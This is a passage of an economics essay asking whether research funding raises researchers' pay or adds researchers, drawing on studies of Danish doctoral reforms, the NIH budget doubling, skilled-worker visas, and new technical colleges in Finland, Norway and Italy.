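Two leading departments, at Texas A&M and the University of Texas at Austin, tried to limit the growth because they feared producing too many graduates, but other universities took the students instead. This is almost the opposite of the resistance Romer expected from universities. The departments' fears were justified, because universities produced more petroleum engineers than the industry was hiring, and then oil prices fell.

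Richard Freeman explained this cycle of shortage and glut in 1971. When pay rises, more students enrol, but they don't graduate for several years, so pay stays high and attracts still more students. When they all reach the job market together, pay falls. Fewer students then enrol, which leads to the next shortage. A training subsidy that starts during a shortage can make the cycle worse, because the people it supports may graduate during the glut. A sudden increase in project funding can start the cycle.

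In *Falling Behind?* (2014), the demographer Michael Teitelbaum counted five rounds since the Second World War in which leaders warned of a shortage of scientists, the government responded with more money, and a boom ended in a bust. He found little evidence of a general shortage. Freeman and Salzman recount how, in the 1980s, business leaders and officials, including some at the National Science Foundation, misused figures on supply and demand to predict shortages, and the foundation's head eventually apologised.

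If Teitelbaum is right, the main worry about project grants, that they will mostly raise researchers' pay, is much weaker. That happens when there is nobody else to hire, but about a third of the 70,000 to 75,000 people who graduate in engineering in the United States each year take jobs in other fields because they find them more attractive. That is more than 23,000 possible recruits a year. Some would presumably stay in engineering for better jobs, and the government wouldn't have to train them again.

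However, Teitelbaum's history isn't a good argument for sudden increases in project money either. Several of the booms he described came from government spending on research and defence, and the people drawn in by that money suffered when it ran out. His evidence supports steady funding more than choosing grants over fellowships.

It is also risky to generalise from petroleum engineers to all of science. They need only a four-year degree, and a small speciality can grow fivefold by attracting students who would otherwise have become mechanical or chemical engineers. The total number of engineers may hardly change. A field that needs people with doctorates will respond more slowly, and science as a whole can't recruit from neighbouring sciences. Romer's figures for all engineering showed no such growth in undergraduate degrees.

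The journalist Colin Macilwain went further than Teitelbaum and argued that promoting science careers does harm. In a *Nature* column quoted in Hill's *Leave science careers to the market*, Macilwain estimated that American schemes to promote science and engineering cost perhaps $600 for each child who goes through school. He thought the schemes damaged science by "inflating supply and depressing demand" for scientists and engineers. On this view, employers support the schemes because a larger supply of candidates lets them pay less.

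Economists who favour training mostly agree that it lowers researchers' pay, but Van Reenen counts this as an advantage. Macilwain considers the lower pay from the scientists' side. His claim about demand is harder to defend, because employers normally want to hire more people when salaries are lower. But he has a point about who should pay for training. A company that needs chemists can raise salaries until enough people train, so a public programme that trains them for free saves the company money. This argument is weaker for research that benefits everyone, because companies won't pay enough for it even when chemists' salaries are low.

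Hill took Macilwain's argument seriously but doubted that governments could act on it. If one country stopped promoting science, salaries would take a while to respond, and meanwhile companies would recruit from abroad. School programmes also teach science to children who will never work in it, and Hill thought this was arguably their more important purpose.

Students may also want to enter a field but have nowhere to learn it. For much of the twentieth century, few Black Americans became engineers, because private employers discriminated against them and historically Black colleges offered few engineering courses. As these barriers began to fall, businesses and foundations helped the colleges, led by six of them, to set up programmes in engineering and computer science. Catherine Weinberger found that students enrolled in large numbers, and that those who entered these fields did better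 in the job market than graduates in other occupations or from earlier generations. The jobs gave students a reason to train, but they could not do so until the colleges created places for them.

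## The case for combining both, in an order set by the budget

People become researchers only if they want to do research, can afford the training and can find a place to train. A government can subsidise research to make it more attractive, help students with the cost of a doctorate, or pay universities to take more of them. In *Tapping into Talent*, Akcigit, Pearce and Prato (2025) compared these policies using a model of the economy and concluded that a government with little money should spend all of it on helping students. One with more should also subsidise research, and only one with a large budget should add doctoral places.

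The economists chose the model's numbers to match detailed Danish records, but the conclusions about what to fund come from simulations.

### Who gets a doctoral place

People in the model differ in talent, family income and how much they like research. Universities have a fixed number of doctoral places and give them to the most talented people who apply and can pay. Everyone else works in production. With the notation slightly simplified,

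N = T × A × P

Here N is the share of people who become researchers, which was about 1% before Denmark's reforms. In the model, 34% of people are talented enough for the universities to admit (T), 41% can afford a doctorate (A), and 7% would choose research over other work (P). Akcigit and colleagues describe A as about a third, but their formula and values give 41%.

The number of places determines N, so if more people can afford a doctorate, T has to fall. Universities then become choosier, and the average researcher becomes more talented.

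A researcher's output depends on talent and equipment:

q = φ × z^0.72 × a^0.28

In this equation q is the quantity of ideas, z is talent, a is equipment, and φ is how often ideas succeed. More talented researchers buy proportionally more equipment, so someone with twice the talent produces twice as many ideas. Firms buy the ideas to improve their products, which makes the economy grow:

growth rate = N × average talent × ideas per unit of talent

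A research subsidy raises the price researchers get for their ideas. By the model's formulas, a 10% higher price raises a given researcher's income by about 14% but their output by only about 4%, before counting the taxes that pay for the subsidy. This is close to what Romer feared. But higher incomes also persuade some talented people to choose research, who take places from less talented applicants.

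Education subsidies improve the average in a similar way, by letting talented people from poorer families compete for places. They don't add any researchers either. Only new places do that, and universities have to admit less talented students to fill them. The model therefore supports education subsidies as a way to change who gets trained, whereas Romer argues for training more people.

### What happened in Denmark

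Akcigit and colleagues linked records on education, income and patents to the IQ scores of about 500,000 men who had taken the Danish military's test, usually at 18. About 0.5% of men with a median score started a doctorate, and 6% to 7% of those in the top percentile did. Among people with the same IQ, those with richer fathers were more likely to start a doctorate.

Even among men in the top 1% for IQ whose fathers were in the richest 5%, about 90% never started a doctorate. The model accounts for this by assuming that many people would rather do something else.

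From 2002, the Danish government introduced research subsidies for companies and grants for doctoral students, and required universities to take more students. Universities admitted 1,215 new doctoral students in 2003 and 2,605 in 2013, according to the Danish research ministry's report *Ph.d.-uddannelsen i tal*. As the number rose, the average IQ of new students fell about six points from the 83rd percentile in ten years. The larger year groups produced more patents in total but fewer per person.

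When Akcigit and colleagues put the actual reforms into the model, it produced a fall in IQ of about the same size. This is a good test because they had set up the model with data from before the reforms. A fall wasn't inevitable either, since the subsidies pushed average talent up while the new places pushed it down.

But the test only covers students with IQ scores, and those were nearly all Danish men. Between 2003 and 2013, women rose from 41% to 49% of new doctoral students, and international students from 13% to 26%. If the share of women was the same among Danish and foreign students, Danish men fell from about half of the intake to 38%. The other students' talent could have risen or fallen without affecting the IQ figures.

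The age of the students may also have mattered. The scores go back only to 1995, so few of the men with scores who started a doctorate in 2002 can have been much older than 25. Those who started in 2012 could have been 35. If men who start young tend to have higher IQs, the average IQ of new doctoral students with scores would have fallen even if universities had kept the same standards.

PhD supervisors in Denmark didn't report a general decline in their students. In a survey for the Danish Ministry of Higher Education and Science's *The Danish PhD programme* (2017), 24% thought students were better than ten years earlier and 48% thought they were about the same. According to University Post's *PhDs in Denmark have got better*, 16% thought they were worse. Foreign reviewers rated 76% of theses good or very good, up from 68% in a 1999 survey. Supervisors may not want to criticise their own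 students, and the ministry was assessing its own policy. But the geneticist Eske Willerslev, who had complained in 2012 that universities were admitting unsuitable students, accepted the findings and suggested that highly motivated students from abroad might have helped.

### The same money spent in three ways

Akcigit and colleagues simulated spending about 0.25% of GDP a year, the cost of a 10% research subsidy, on each policy. The table shows the long-run results, from a starting growth rate of 1% a year.

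| Policy | Change relative to baseline growth | Growth rate | Average IQ percentile of researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.000% | 83 |
| Research subsidy | +6.4% | 1.064% | 84 |
| Education subsidy | +9.6% | 1.096% | 87 |
| More doctoral places | +3.8% | 1.038% | 78 |

Education subsidies raise growth by 50% more than research subsidies do, but the difference is only 0.03 percentage points a year. New training places come last in the funding order because the extra researchers are less talented. If producing ideas didn't require equipment, the research subsidy would raise growth by only 3.9%, so more than a third of its effect depends on equipment.

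Research subsidies work faster, because existing researchers can buy more equipment immediately. Education subsidies improve only new researchers, who replace about 2.5% of the total each year. In a simulation with twice the budget, education subsidies took about nine years to raise growth by more than research subsidies did, and more than ten years to reach half of their full effect.

After nine years, the economy with research subsidies is still larger because it has grown faster up to that point. A government interested in the total gain would have to wait longer for education subsidies to produce the larger one. The model also leaves out the time people spend studying, and a Danish doctorate takes about four years. The real delay could therefore be longer than nine years, which matters to funders in a hurry, as some in alignment research are.

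### What to fund first

If the budget is below 0.6% of GDP, Akcigit and colleagues would spend all of it on education subsidies. Between 0.6% and 1.2%, they would divide it between education and research, and above 1.2% they would also add places. The next table converts their recommended shares into amounts.

| Total budget, as a share of GDP | Education subsidies | Research subsidies | New places |
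|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.50% (all of it) | – | – |
| 1% | 0.58% (58% of budget) | 0.42% (42%) | – |
| 2% | 0.70% (35% of budget) | 0.92% (46%) | 0.38% (19%) |

Education subsidies come first because helping a student costs the same regardless of talent, whereas using higher research income to attract the most talented people costs more because they have better alternatives. Once everyone who wants a doctorate can afford one, further education subsidies achieve nothing. Spending on them therefore hardly grows after the budget passes 0.6% of GDP, while their share of the budget falls from 100% to 35%.

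The subsidy needed for everyone to afford a doctorate depends on an assumption about family incomes. In the model, even the poorest family can pay 64% of the cost, so a 36% subsidy is enough. If some families could pay nothing, the government would have to offer them much more.

The order is easier to accept than the percentages of GDP. Researchers make up 1% of the model's workers and have 40-year careers, so about one worker in 4,000 starts a doctorate each year. Sharing 0.6% of GDP among them would give each one 24 times what an average worker produces in a year. Danish doctoral students earn about 26% less than comparable people, which over three years costs them less than a year's pay. Making up the difference would cost roughly 0.02% of GDP. Even with generous support for living costs, it is hard to see how a real government could usefully spend 0.6%.

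If education subsidies are this cheap, the argument for starting with them is stronger, but a government would also run out of students to help much sooner. It would then have most of its budget left for research subsidies and new places, and which of those should come first depends heavily on what a place costs.

*Tapping into talent* (Akcigit, Pearce and Prato, 2020) summarised an earlier version of the model, in which education subsidies became the most effective policy after five to ten years. In that version, spending 0.5% of GDP raised long-run growth by 5.4% if it went to research subsidies and by 1.9% if it went to new places. If places cost half as much, the effect of new places rose to 9.7%.

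The advantage of education subsidies also depended on which costs were counted. Education subsidies raised growth by 20.1% in the earlier version, but by only 3.6% when the cost of education included living expenses before the doctorate. Research subsidies then raised growth more, and the best use of a small budget was to spend it all on them.

### Can students really not afford a doctorate?

The model's strongest result depends on most talented people being unable to pay for a doctorate. If everyone could pay, education subsidies would have no effect. The figure of 41% of talented people who can pay comes from Akcigit and colleagues' assumption that a doctorate costs as much as the average family income in the model, not from the Danish records. Among the 82.5% of people whose talent is unrelated to their parents' income, only 29% have families with at least that income and so can pay.

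This may not hold in Denmark, where tuition is free and doctoral students earn about three-quarters of what comparable workers do. *Estimating the Effect of Student Aid on College Enrollment* (Nielsen, Sørensen and Taber, 2010) studies a 1988 reform that made Danish student grants more generous and ended means-testing for nearly all students. An extra $1,000 a year raised college enrolment by 1.35 percentage points, compared with 3 to 5 points in most American studies. The paper concludes that difficulty borrowing kept few Danes out of college, largely because the grants were already generous.

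Their study was about starting college, whereas doctoral students give up income at an age when they could be earning a good salary. Someone supporting parents or children may find that impossible. But the Danish evidence makes it hard to believe that 59% of people can't afford a doctorate.

Richer families could also help their children into research without paying for anything. Akcigit and colleagues found that fathers' income still mattered among people whose parents had doctorates, so knowing about research careers from a parent doesn't explain the whole gap. Other kinds of exposure, such as the contact with inventors that Bell and his co-authors studied, might help explain it, and a subsidy wouldn't provide that contact.

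*Does the Cream Always Rise to the Top?* (Celik, 2022) found something similar by comparing American families with different surnames. People from richer backgrounds were more likely to become inventors, but people from highly educated backgrounds became more productive inventors. This supports the claim that society wastes talent, but it is weaker evidence that the cost of a doctorate is the reason.

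Akcigit and colleagues expect education subsidies to work better in more unequal countries, where fewer people can afford to study. But who can afford to study also depends on existing funding. The United States is more unequal than Denmark, yet many American doctoral students already have research assistantships. Replacing these with fellowships wouldn't make a doctorate affordable to anyone new. A grant for people who would otherwise have to turn down a doctorate is much closer to the policy in their model.

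### Research without doctorates, and doctorates without research

In the Danish data, 9.8% of people with doctorates have a patent, compared with 0.7% of college graduates. But people without doctorates are far more numerous, and they account for about three-quarters of Danish patents. The model leaves out their ideas, so it exaggerates how much either subsidy can raise growth. When the economists included those ideas in the earlier version, the effect of education subsidies fell from 20.1% to 5.3% and that of research subsidies from 5.4% to 2.7%. Education subsidies still did better, but by much less.

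Even that test left out one advantage of research subsidies. A company with a tax credit can hire an engineer who has a master's degree, which adds a researcher without a new doctoral place. In the model, the number of doctoral places fixes the number of researchers, so it can't show whether research subsidies add researchers, the main question dividing Romer from defenders of project funding. The model also has no project grants. Its research subsidy supports whatever ideas firms want to buy, much as a tax credit does.

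The model also assumes that everyone with a doctorate does research for the rest of their career. In Denmark, health sciences had the largest increase in new doctoral students, from 292 in 2003 to 809 in 2013. Yet 57% of people with doctorates in health sciences work in health and social care, according to the ministry. Some do research in hospitals, but many presumably spend most of their time treating patients.

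New graduates also had more trouble finding work as their numbers grew. About six months after finishing, 3% of those who graduated in 2008 were unemployed, compared with 8% in 2011 and 7% in 2013. The ministry attributed this partly to rising national unemployment, and the largest year groups hadn't graduated yet. Still, the rise is a reason to increase demand for researchers along with the number of training places, though in the model doing both is best only with a large budget.

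New places may be worth more than the model implies if they attract people from abroad. Akcigit and colleagues assume that a country finds all its researchers at home, and leave immigration to later work. Of the international students who completed Danish doctorates in 2009, 41% were still in the country five years later, about twice the share for those who graduated in 2000. But the other 59% had left, so Denmark had paid to train researchers for other countries.

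## Whether project money raises pay or adds researchers

Supporters of training and supporters of project grants disagree most about how much the number of researchers grows when their pay rises (the elasticity of supply, e). Few economists have measured e directly. Most have measured how pay changes when research spending rises, and the same rise in pay can be consistent with very different values of e.

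### Federal spending and scientists' pay

Goolsbee's study is still the evidence usually cited that research money ends up in salaries. It compares federal research spending with the pay of scientists and engineers in the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of American households. The data run from 1968 to 1994, according to Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999).

Romer gives the example of the defence build-up between 1980 and 1984, when federal research spending rose by 11% relative to GDP. Goolsbee's estimates suggest that this raised physicists' pay by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5%, or about half a percent for each 1% of extra spending. Mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers also gained from federal spending over the whole period, but mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, did not.

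Federal spending suits this kind of test better than a tax credit. A firm can claim a credit by relabelling ordinary spending as research, and in the 1990s the tax authorities rejected 20% to 30% of what American firms claimed each year. When the government buys research directly, there is less doubt that demand for research has gone up.

Comparing occupations also helps separate the effect of Pentagon spending from that of a broader rise in demand. Employers wanted more skilled workers of most kinds in the 1980s, which could have raised physicists' pay on its own. But a general rise in demand for engineers should have raised civil engineers' pay too. The comparison is rough because the pay of mining and chemical engineers also depends on commodity prices, and a household survey includes few physicists in any one year.

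A more basic limitation is that the study measures pay and not the number of researchers. In the supply and demand model, pay rises by s/(e + d) percent, where s is the rise in demand and d is the elasticity of demand. Suppose demand for physicists rose by the same 11% as federal spending. Then

e + d = 11 / 6.2 ≈ 1.8

If d is 1, e is about 0.8, and if d is 0.2, e is about 1.6. Noailly, Webbink and Jacobs (2011), in *Should the government stimulate enrolment in science and engineering studies?*, consider a d of about 1 plausible for research workers. Kuehn and Salzman point out that firms can't easily find substitutes for engineering skills, which suggests a lower d, at least in the short run.

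Demand for physicists could also have risen by more than 11%, since so much of the money went to defence, or by less, since universities and private firms employ physicists too. With d at 1, a 7% rise in demand would put e at about 0.1, and a 20% rise would put it at about 2.2. So the pay estimates are good evidence that supply wasn't perfectly elastic, but they don't show that it was close to fixed.

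### What "30 to 50% too high" means

Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of research policy's effect may be 30% to 50% too high because they include higher pay as if it were more research. If so, a policy estimated to increase research by 10% would really increase it by 6.7% to 7.7%, and raises would account for the rest.

Goolsbee's own correction implies that between a quarter and a third of the measured effect was pay. That is much less than some accounts of the study suggest. Forbes ASAP, for example, reported that most of the money had gone into salaries instead of more research.

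The raises also affect employers who receive no government money. When defence contractors bid up the pay of electrical engineers, a computer manufacturer has to pay more for the same engineers and does less research. Goolsbee called this direct crowding out of private invention. He accepted that higher pay could eventually attract people to science, but thought raising everyone's salary was a roundabout way to recruit them.

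### Studies that count staff as well as spending

A better test would measure spending and employment together, as Wolff and Reinthaler (2008) did for business research in a group of rich countries in *The effectiveness of subsidies revisited*. They found that subsidies increased research spending by roughly 20% more than they increased research employment, and suggested that higher pay could explain the gap. An earlier draft of the paper put the gap at 20% to 30% and reported that raising the direct subsidy rate by one percentage point increased business research employment by at least 1% in the long run.

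With two assumptions, the gap gives a rough value for e. Suppose firms buy equipment in proportion to their staff, and equipment prices don't change. Let λ be the share of research spending that goes on pay. If staff numbers rise by n% and pay rises by p%, spending rises by n + λp percent. Spending therefore grows faster than staff by a fraction k = λp/n. Since e is n/p,

e = λ / k

If pay makes up 60% of spending, a 20% gap gives an e of 3 and a 30% gap gives an e of 2. Goolsbee's 30% to 50% gives values between 1.2 and 2. On this calculation, the number of researchers grows faster than their pay in both studies, though people often cite them as warnings about wages.

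The true figures may be lower. A firm can hire research staff from a university, which adds to business research but not to the country's total. It can also reclassify engineers it already employs as researchers to qualify for a subsidy. But if firms used some of the money to buy more equipment per researcher, pay rose by less than the calculation assumes and e is higher.

The best Dutch evidence on tax credits concerns only pay. *Do R&D tax incentives lead to higher wages for R&D workers?* (Lokshin and Mohnen, 2013) studies a scheme that covers part of the wages of firms' research staff. Using firm-level data from 1997 to 2004, it estimates that a 1% increase in the share of wages covered raised research pay by 0.2% in the short run and 0.24% in the long run.

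The share of extra subsidy that goes into higher pay depends on how much of researchers' wages the scheme already covers. Raising the subsidy from 20% to 22% of wages is a 10% increase, which would raise pay by about 2%, so researchers would receive roughly all of the extra money. Raising it from 40% to 44% is also a 10% increase and would also raise pay by about 2%, but researchers would then receive only about half of the extra money.

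Scarcity may not have caused these raises. If it had, the raises should have shrunk as more people trained, but the long-run effect is slightly larger than the short-run one. Firms may instead have shared the subsidy with their staff.

Wages in the wider Dutch market support that reading. Noailly and colleagues found that men with university degrees in science and engineering earned about as much per hour as economics graduates in 1979 and 1985, but 10% less in 1996 and 13% less in 2002. Relative to graduates in all other subjects, pay fell more for scientists and engineers in private-sector research than for those in other jobs. There was no sign of a shortage in vacancies or unemployment either. A tax credit could therefore raise research pay in individual firms even while scientists were becoming less scarce across the country.

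### Why supply looks fixed at first

Students seem to respond to pay and prospects. In *The Engineering Labor Market*, Ryoo and Rosen (2004) modelled the American market with students who try to forecast demand for engineers. The model fitted the data reasonably well, and they described enrolment as "remarkably sensitive" to career prospects. According to Lynn, Salzman and Kuehn's *Dynamics of Engineering Labor Markets*, American students accounted for almost all of the rapid growth in petroleum engineering graduates. Noailly and colleagues knew Ryoo and Rosen's work but still thought there was no credible figure for how much enrolment responds to pay.

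Sensitive enrolment can go along with a workforce that hardly grows for years, because each year's graduates are a small part of the total. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, describe the number of researchers in the way economists usually describe a stock of machines:

K(this year) = I + (1 − δ) × K(last year)

Here K is the number of researchers, I is the number who enter this year, and δ is the share who leave.

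Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, and each year 5% leave and 50 new ones replace them. If a permanent 10% raise in pay attracts 20% more entrants, which is a strong response, 60 arrive each year instead of 50. The field then has only 1,010 researchers after the first larger class arrives, about 1,045 after five such classes and 1,080 after ten, and it eventually approaches 1,200. The elasticity of supply is therefore 0.1 after one class, 0.45 after five, 0.8 after ten and eventually 2. If the entrants need a six-year doctorate, the first larger class arrives six years after the raise.

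The same field would need 150 entrants instead of 50 to grow by 10% in a single year, and few departments could teach three times as many students. Freeman and Van Reenen argue that governments should increase research spending gradually because costs like these rise faster than the size of the expansion.

The number of researchers has clearly not been fixed over several decades. Figures in Van Reenen's chapter show that the United States had 5.3 researchers per 1,000 employees in 1981 and 9.2 in 2017. South Korea went from 6.3 in 2001 to 15.3 in 2018. Romer's figures, which stopped in the 1990s, had shown no strong trend since the late 1960s. The later growth doesn't give a value for e, because pay, education and immigration all changed too. Still, Romer's starting assumption of a fixed number of researchers is much more accurate over a few years than over a generation.

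### What happened when the NIH budget doubled

The annual NIH budget roughly doubled from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003. Few research fields ever see such a large increase in demand. Freeman and Van Reenen expected it to raise young researchers' pay in particular, but their evidence covers jobs and grants rather than pay.

Their budget figures give some evidence about pay. Spending rose by 76% after adjustment for consumer prices, but by 66% after adjustment for the Biomedical R&D Price Index, which tracks the cost of medical research inputs, including labour. The cost of medical research therefore rose about 6% more than consumer prices in five years, and some of that difference would probably have arisen without the extra spending. If the supply of researchers had been fixed and all the money had gone into raises, the difference would have been many times larger.

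This evidence is weaker than it looks, because an index of research costs doesn't measure what biologists earned. The NIH is also only one source of demand for biologists, since drug companies hire many of the same people.

The number of scientists also rose by far less than 66%. Postdoctoral researchers in the biological sciences increased by 18% and senior faculty in the life sciences by 13%. The number of principal investigators, the scientists who run the funded labs, barely changed.

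Much of the money went into larger grants. Between 1997 and 2003, the number of new awards of the NIH's main project grant rose by 30%, and their average value rose by 59%, from about $217,000 to $345,000. A larger grant can pay for technicians, equipment, more postdocs or higher salaries, and the grant records don't separate these. Freeman and Van Reenen found it hard to show that the doubling of the NIH's budget had raised scientific output.

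Young scientists gained jobs more than independence. First-time winners received 1,545 of these grants in 1998 and 1,720 in 2003, an increase of 11%, while grants to previous winners rose by 20%. Then the budget stopped growing, and by 2006 first-time winners received 1,384 grants, fewer than before the doubling began. Scientists aged 35 or younger received 3% of the grants in 2005, down from 22% in 1980. Freeman and Van Reenen don't blame the doubling for that decline, which began much earlier, but the extra money didn't reverse it.

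Federal support had added researchers in a similar way before. According to Romer, the number of people working at American universities within three years of earning a doctorate in natural science or engineering rose from about 17,000 in the early 1980s to 23,000 by 1995. The number with faculty jobs stayed at about 8,500, so the whole increase of about 6,000 was in postdoctoral and other non-faculty posts.

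Many people may have taken these jobs despite worsening prospects because they wanted to keep doing science. Romer cites work by Scott Stern, who found that people with doctorates will accept substantially lower pay if they can do so. Where many of them are waiting for a research job at the going rate, a project grant can add researchers without raising pay. Supply is then very elastic until everyone waiting has a job. A lab that needs an experienced specialist has no such queue and will probably have to outbid another lab.

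### Researchers from abroad

Many of the additional postdocs during the NIH doubling were foreign-born, and about half of those had earned their doctorates outside the United States. Labs could hire these already trained researchers much faster than American universities could produce new graduates. Temporary work visas, which Congress expanded in 1990, let employers bring in an engineer within about a year.

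Foreign students also responded more strongly than American students when U.S. universities expanded doctoral training. Noncitizens earned about 4,500 of the 6,500 doctorates a year that were added between 1986 and 1995, the growth Romer described.

These figures don't measure a response to pay, because more students from China and elsewhere became able to study abroad in those years, and some would have come without any new research money. But the fields they worked in suggest that demand for researchers mattered. In 1993, 40% of people in the United States with engineering doctorates were foreign-born, as were 39% of those with computer science doctorates. In the social sciences, where employers wanted fewer new PhDs, the share was 13%.

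Two studies of the H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, seem to disagree about how much immigration adds to research. William Kerr and William Lincoln studied large changes in the number of visas. When the government admitted more people, the cities and firms that relied most on the visa employed more immigrant scientists and engineers, and inventors there with Indian and Chinese names patented more. Kerr and Lincoln found little effect on native-born scientists, so the total number of scientists and engineers rose.

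Kirk Doran, Alexander Gelber and Adam Isen compared firms that won the visa lotteries for the 2006 and 2007 fiscal years with firms that lost. Winning an extra visa had no significant effect on a firm's patents, and the new worker largely replaced someone else the firm would have employed.

The second comparison is fairer because chance decided which firms won the lottery. But it tracks only firms, and a worker whom one firm no longer needs may do research at another. Kerr and Lincoln's city totals would include that worker, although cities that rely on visas may have been growing for other reasons. For project grants, it matters more that universities and many non-profit research institutes don't have to enter the lottery. The firms that do enter hired many programmers and other staff who weren't researchers, so the lottery results are a poor guide to what happens when a university lab hires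 a biologist from abroad.

Van Reenen reports that H-1B visas rose by 52,000 between 1991 and 2015, to 175,000. Visas for exchange visitors, who include many researchers but also many other people, rose from about 150,000 to more than 330,000. Much of the growth was in universities, non-profit research institutes and government laboratories.

A government can also quickly cut off recruitment from abroad. In September 2025, President Trump required a $100,000 payment, more than many postdocs earn in a year, for new H-1B petitions for workers outside the country. The requirement was initially for one year and had no general exemption for universities. An elasticity of researcher supply estimated when labs could recruit freely from abroad would be much too high for a period when they couldn't.

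Noailly and colleagues consider foreign recruitment a reason to subsidize research rather than training. If Dutch firms can hire from abroad, a research subsidy adds researchers without raising pay much. Hiring from abroad also keeps salaries down, which makes science less attractive to Dutch students and weakens a policy of training more of them. In 2000, however, only 4% of research staff in the Netherlands were foreign. Their number was growing by 7.3% a year, which added about 0.3% a year to the total research workforce. A small country could eventually gain many researchers this way, but not quickly enough to meet a sudden large increase in demand.

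### Who gains from a grant

For the first year or two after an increase in project money, an e of 0.1 to 0.5 seems reasonable for a field that needs people with doctorates and can't recruit many from elsewhere. Over five to ten years, the evidence fits an e of about 1 to 3, and the upper end is more likely where labs can hire from abroad or have postdocs waiting for positions. Both ranges are rough, and the higher one comes mainly from studies of business research and depends on assumptions about how firms spend the money.

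The table shows what different values mean for a small increase in a field's total pay bill, when average pay is $100,000.

| Elasticity of supply | Share of the extra pay bill that goes to raises | Cost of each additional researcher per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 83% | $600,000 |
| 0.5 | 67% | $300,000 |
| 1 | 50% | $200,000 |
| 2 | 33% | $150,000 |
| 3 | 25% | $133,000 |

In the early years, project money mainly benefits people who already have the skills the new projects need, even if they never work on one, and it mainly hurts employers without grants.

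Later, more of the money goes to new researchers, who may be doctoral students attracted by the earlier raises or scientists from abroad. A three-year programme could end before the first of those students graduates, having funded most of the raises but few of the new researchers.

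## Whether training money produces people who stay in research

When a government pays 100 people to train as researchers, their field can gain far fewer than 100 researchers. Some would have trained anyway, at their own expense or with other funding. Others leave research for different work. Van Reenen expects training to raise innovation only if this shortfall is limited. He found few studies of specific measures to enlarge the scientific workforce.

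Some of the best evidence comes from Finland, Norway and Italy, which opened higher technical education to many more people between the late 1950s and the 1970s, long enough ago to see what happened afterwards.

### Engineers who grew up near a new university

Until 1959, anyone who wanted a university degree in engineering in Finland had to go to Helsinki or Turku, both in the south. The University of Oulu, more than 600 kilometres north of Helsinki, began teaching engineering that year. Tampere followed in 1965 and Lappeenranta in 1969. The number of new engineering students rose from 600 a year to 1,800 in less than 20 years.

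Engineers patent more than other people, but perhaps only because inventive people choose engineering. To test whether studying engineering itself leads people to invent, Toivanen and Väänänen (2011), in *Education and Invention*, used the distance from each person's birthplace to the nearest technical university when that person turned 18. They assumed that this distance affected whether people studied engineering but did not otherwise affect whether they invented anything. They linked Finnish population records to US patents applied for between 1988 and 1996.

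Living 100 kilometres closer raised the chance of getting a university engineering degree by about a tenth. This effect was small because only about 2% of people had such a degree, but every three additional engineers produced about one additional US patent over the nine years. About 15 in every 100 of these engineers became inventors because of their degree, whereas a simple comparison of engineers with other people gives an estimate of only 5 in 100.

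So the new universities seem to have attracted people who were more inventive than the usual engineering student. Denmark's experience would have suggested the opposite, since average IQ fell there as doctoral places expanded. Toivanen and Väänänen think that some inventive people don't normally go to university, and that having one closer persuaded them to go. However, the data are consistent with any figure from about 2 to 29, not just 15. The estimate of 15 could also be too high if technical universities tend to be near industries that patent a lot.

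The claim that the three universities led to 20% more patents comes from a rougher calculation. Toivanen and Väänänen estimated that Finns would have obtained about 20% fewer patents, or 13% fewer in the most cautious version, if everyone's nearest technical university had been the one in Helsinki. Relative to that lower number, the estimated gain from the three universities is 15% to 25%. The calculation leaves out whatever the additional engineers would have achieved in other careers.

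It is also hard to say how many of the additional engineers stayed in research. Even on the central estimate, their degrees led only about 15 in every 100 to become inventors. Some of the rest may have done research that never led to a US patent, while others presumably built bridges or ran factories.

### Colleges that did no research

The Finnish universities also did research, which could account for some of the patents. Norway offers a better test of the effect of training alone. From 1969, its government opened regional colleges that taught two- and three-year courses and produced almost no research. Hardly any of their teachers had a doctorate before the 1990s. Any increase in research nearby was therefore probably due to the supply of graduates.

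Carneiro, Liu and Salvanes (2018), in *The Supply of Skill and Endogenous Technical Change*, compared municipalities that got a college with municipalities that didn't. Eight years after opening, the average college's full-time enrollment equaled about a quarter of the number of college-educated workers in the area in 1970. Local firms' spending on research rose by more than 80%, and the time their staff spent on it more than doubled.

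Those figures come from a few surveys of larger firms, the first of which took place after the first colleges had opened. The estimate for staff time is also much less precise when each municipality can have its own trend. A company could have moved its laboratory within Norway to be near the graduates, in which case the country gained less than the municipality did. The surveys also count research by firm, so they can't show how many of the new graduates did any of it.

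In Norway, the earnings of college-educated workers rose relative to other workers' after a college opened, and the gap was about 10 percentage points wider after 15 years. This is surprising because, in the simple model of supply and demand, training more people lowers their pay. Carneiro and colleagues argue that firms which could suddenly hire many graduates adopted technology and ways of working that made graduates more valuable. Demand for graduates therefore rose too, a few years after supply.

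The timing fits this explanation. In the first years, earnings rose mostly for older graduates, because they benefited from the new technology without competing directly with the new colleges' graduates. The changes were also much larger around colleges that taught science and technology.

If the same thing happens with researchers, fewer government-trained researchers will leave research for lack of jobs than the model predicts. But most of these graduates had two or three years of higher education and went into ordinary jobs. A company that reorganises around cheap, plentiful technicians won't necessarily do the same for a few dozen people with doctorates.

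### Where Italy's new graduates went

Before 1961, Italian students from industrial high schools, which trained technicians for factories, couldn't take university degrees in science or engineering. A law that year admitted a limited number of them, and the limit was gone by 1965. New students in these subjects amounted to 11.1% of all high-school graduates in 1960 and 18.6% in 1965.

Bianchi and Giorcelli's *Scientific Education and Innovation* (2017) followed 46,473 people who finished high school in Milan between 1958 and 1973, using school and university archives, social security records and patents issued up to 2010. Students from academic high schools were the comparison group because they had always been able to study science at university.

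Among industrial students who finished school between 1961 and 1968, the chance of becoming an inventor didn't change measurably, and it fell by 1.1 percentage points among those who finished later. Those who patented anything became 21 to 26 percentage points more likely to do so in medicine, chemistry or information technology. These findings are less encouraging than Van Reenen's summary, which describes an increase in innovation, weakened by graduates who left for fields such as finance.

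The overall figures combine opposite changes among stronger and weaker students. The table shows the change in the chance of becoming an inventor for industrial students who earned a science or engineering degree, compared with similar students from before the reform and adjusted for changes among academic students.

| Year of finishing high school | Top quarter by school grades | Other students |
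|---|---|---|
| 1961–64 | −0.4 points | +6.6 points |
| 1965–68 | −6.8 points | +7.9 points |
| 1969–73 | −6.3 points | +5.3 points |

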